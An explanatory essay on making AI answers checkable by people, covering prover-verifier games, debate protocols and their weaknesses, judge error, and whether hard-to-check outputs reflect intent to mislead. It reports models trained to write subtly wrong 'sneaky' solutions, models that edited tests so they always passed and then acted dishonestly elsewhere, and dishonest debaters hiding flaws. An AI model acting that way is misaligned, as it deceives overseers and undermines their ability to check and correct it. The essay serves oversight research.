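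This works because of the sneaky role. If wrong solutions can easily copy a style, the checker learns not to rely on that style, so helpful solutions have to take a form that makes errors visible. Similarly, mortgage sellers with good loans kept a larger first-loss slice, which was expensive for sellers of bad loans to copy.

By the last round, people judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the original model's. The model was considerably more accurate than at the start, but still less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the two models' accuracy at about 60 and 80 per cent respectively.

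A checker with about a thousandth of the large model's computing power worked well. Training became unstable when the checker had only a ten-thousandth, and a checker as large as the model did not get better at resisting tricks. The method also requires known answers for training, which most market reports lack, unlike school mathematics problems.

Kim and Lee tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy by dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that a checker can follow it, keeping the same answer. On their test, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent. A single model doing both jobs was right 22.3 per cent of the time.

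This is promising but preliminary. The models were small and old. Kim and Lee observed that the solutions became shorter and better structured, but did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the single model may have done badly partly because it could not reason before writing its proof. A translation gives the reader an argument for the answer, but not necessarily the reasoning the solver used to reach it.

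### Arguments too large to check

Some correct answers may have no short explanation that a layperson could check. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. If one makes a false claim, the other points to the weakest part of the argument, and they repeat this until the dispute concerns a single step that the judge can check without reading the whole argument.

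Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and found a serious weakness, which they described in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can build an argument that both sides know is flawed, though neither knows where the flaw is.

For example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and says that each one contains no factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false but can't say which without finding a factor, and that may be practically impossible.

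Checking a few steps of a long argument at random barely helps. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 finds the error 2 per cent of the time. An honest argument can be just as long, and its opponent can also claim it has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano could build misleading arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying, and saw no obvious way to tell them from honest ones.

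*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic doesn't have to find the error. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to choose a claim whose estimate is too high or too low and say which.

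Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true claim, where the estimate is off by only ten points, so its reward will be small. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding an error from both sides.

But an estimator can also defeat a sound argument that depends on every step being correct, by casting a little doubt on many of the steps. To be sure of winning, an honest prover needs an argument that survives small errors, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. They corrected their main theorem because an early version defined stability wrongly. The rules reject fragile arguments even when they are true. Grossman's sceptical buyer similarly treats whatever a seller can't demonstrate as worthless.

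*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show how much stability matters. An AI system says that most sound papers in a field support its claim, and lists two thirds of them as support. If the claim is false, no more than half of the papers support it, so at least a quarter of the listed ones are wrong. A critic who checks one listed paper at random has at least a 25 per cent chance of finding an error, and ten such checks raise that to about 94 per cent.

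Now suppose the system lists only 50 papers out of 99. A single wrong paper would overturn the majority, but checking ten of the 50 would find it only 20 per cent of the time. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the critic can win by showing that the argument is this fragile. Honesty is then each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one held only on average.

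Checking gets harder when the supporting claims themselves need support. With three levels of claims, each as well supported as in the two-thirds example, a single line of questioning has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching an error. About 190 such attempts would find one with 95 per cent probability, whereas a full check, with 99 claims under each one, would cover nearly a million claims.

Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules that relies only on human judges' answers to questions can do fundamentally better. To check more fragile arguments, researchers will have to rely on some further structure in human judgement.

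These results also assume that the judge answers each small question correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check that someone has laid out for them, and that an honest model may fail to answer a fair question. If a judge wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound claims and one rejection defeats an argument, a sound argument with ten checks would fail about 40 per cent of the time.

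### Hard tasks, training and intent

An AI system's work may be hard to check because the task itself is hard, because training selected answers that get past raters, or because the model is aiming to mislead, so the difficulty alone does not show concealment.

There is good evidence that some tasks are hard to check even without approval training. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people misjudged more than 40 per cent of the answers about stories and 31 per cent of the programs before that training began. Barnes and Christiano also argue that an expert can be justifiably confident in a conclusion without being able to write an argument that a layperson could verify.

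One way to test whether a task requires a hard-to-read answer is to look for a plainer answer that is equally accurate. Kim and Lee's translations suggest that such answers exist for school mathematics, so the unreadable solutions that Kirchner and colleagues obtained were probably harder to follow than the problems required. A long proof or a large program may have no plainer version that is equally accurate.

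The evidence that training selects for hidden errors is decent but incomplete. It is mainly the amplified preference for length and the faulty programs that passed easy tests. A better experiment would train the same model twice, once on the approval of hurried raters and once on the approval of raters with plenty of time, and then ask new people to judge wrong answers from both versions. If training on hurried ratings makes errors harder to spot, people should accept more of the wrong answers from the version trained that way.

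Evidence that a model aims to mislead is much weaker outside experiments that train it to do so. In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, a model rewarded for misleading wrote "sneaky" solutions with increasingly subtle errors. People found these errors harder to catch in later rounds, although that part of the human study was a pilot with design flaws. The study shows that a model can learn to mislead when rewarded for it, but not that it would start to do so by itself.

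Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result that comes closer. In badly set up programming tasks, models learned to cheat, for example by editing the tests so that they always passed, and some then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to programming. However, this finding does not show that models write obscurely to hide what they have done.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It almost perfectly recognised faulty programs from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than guessing on the model from their own experiment. That model may have had nothing resembling an intention to deceive, or it may have had one that the detector missed.

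A developer's choice of remedy should depend on the cause. If training selected for obscurity, giving raters more time or training the model against a checker should reduce it. But a model that aimed to mislead might adapt to the new check, as the sneaky role did in each round.
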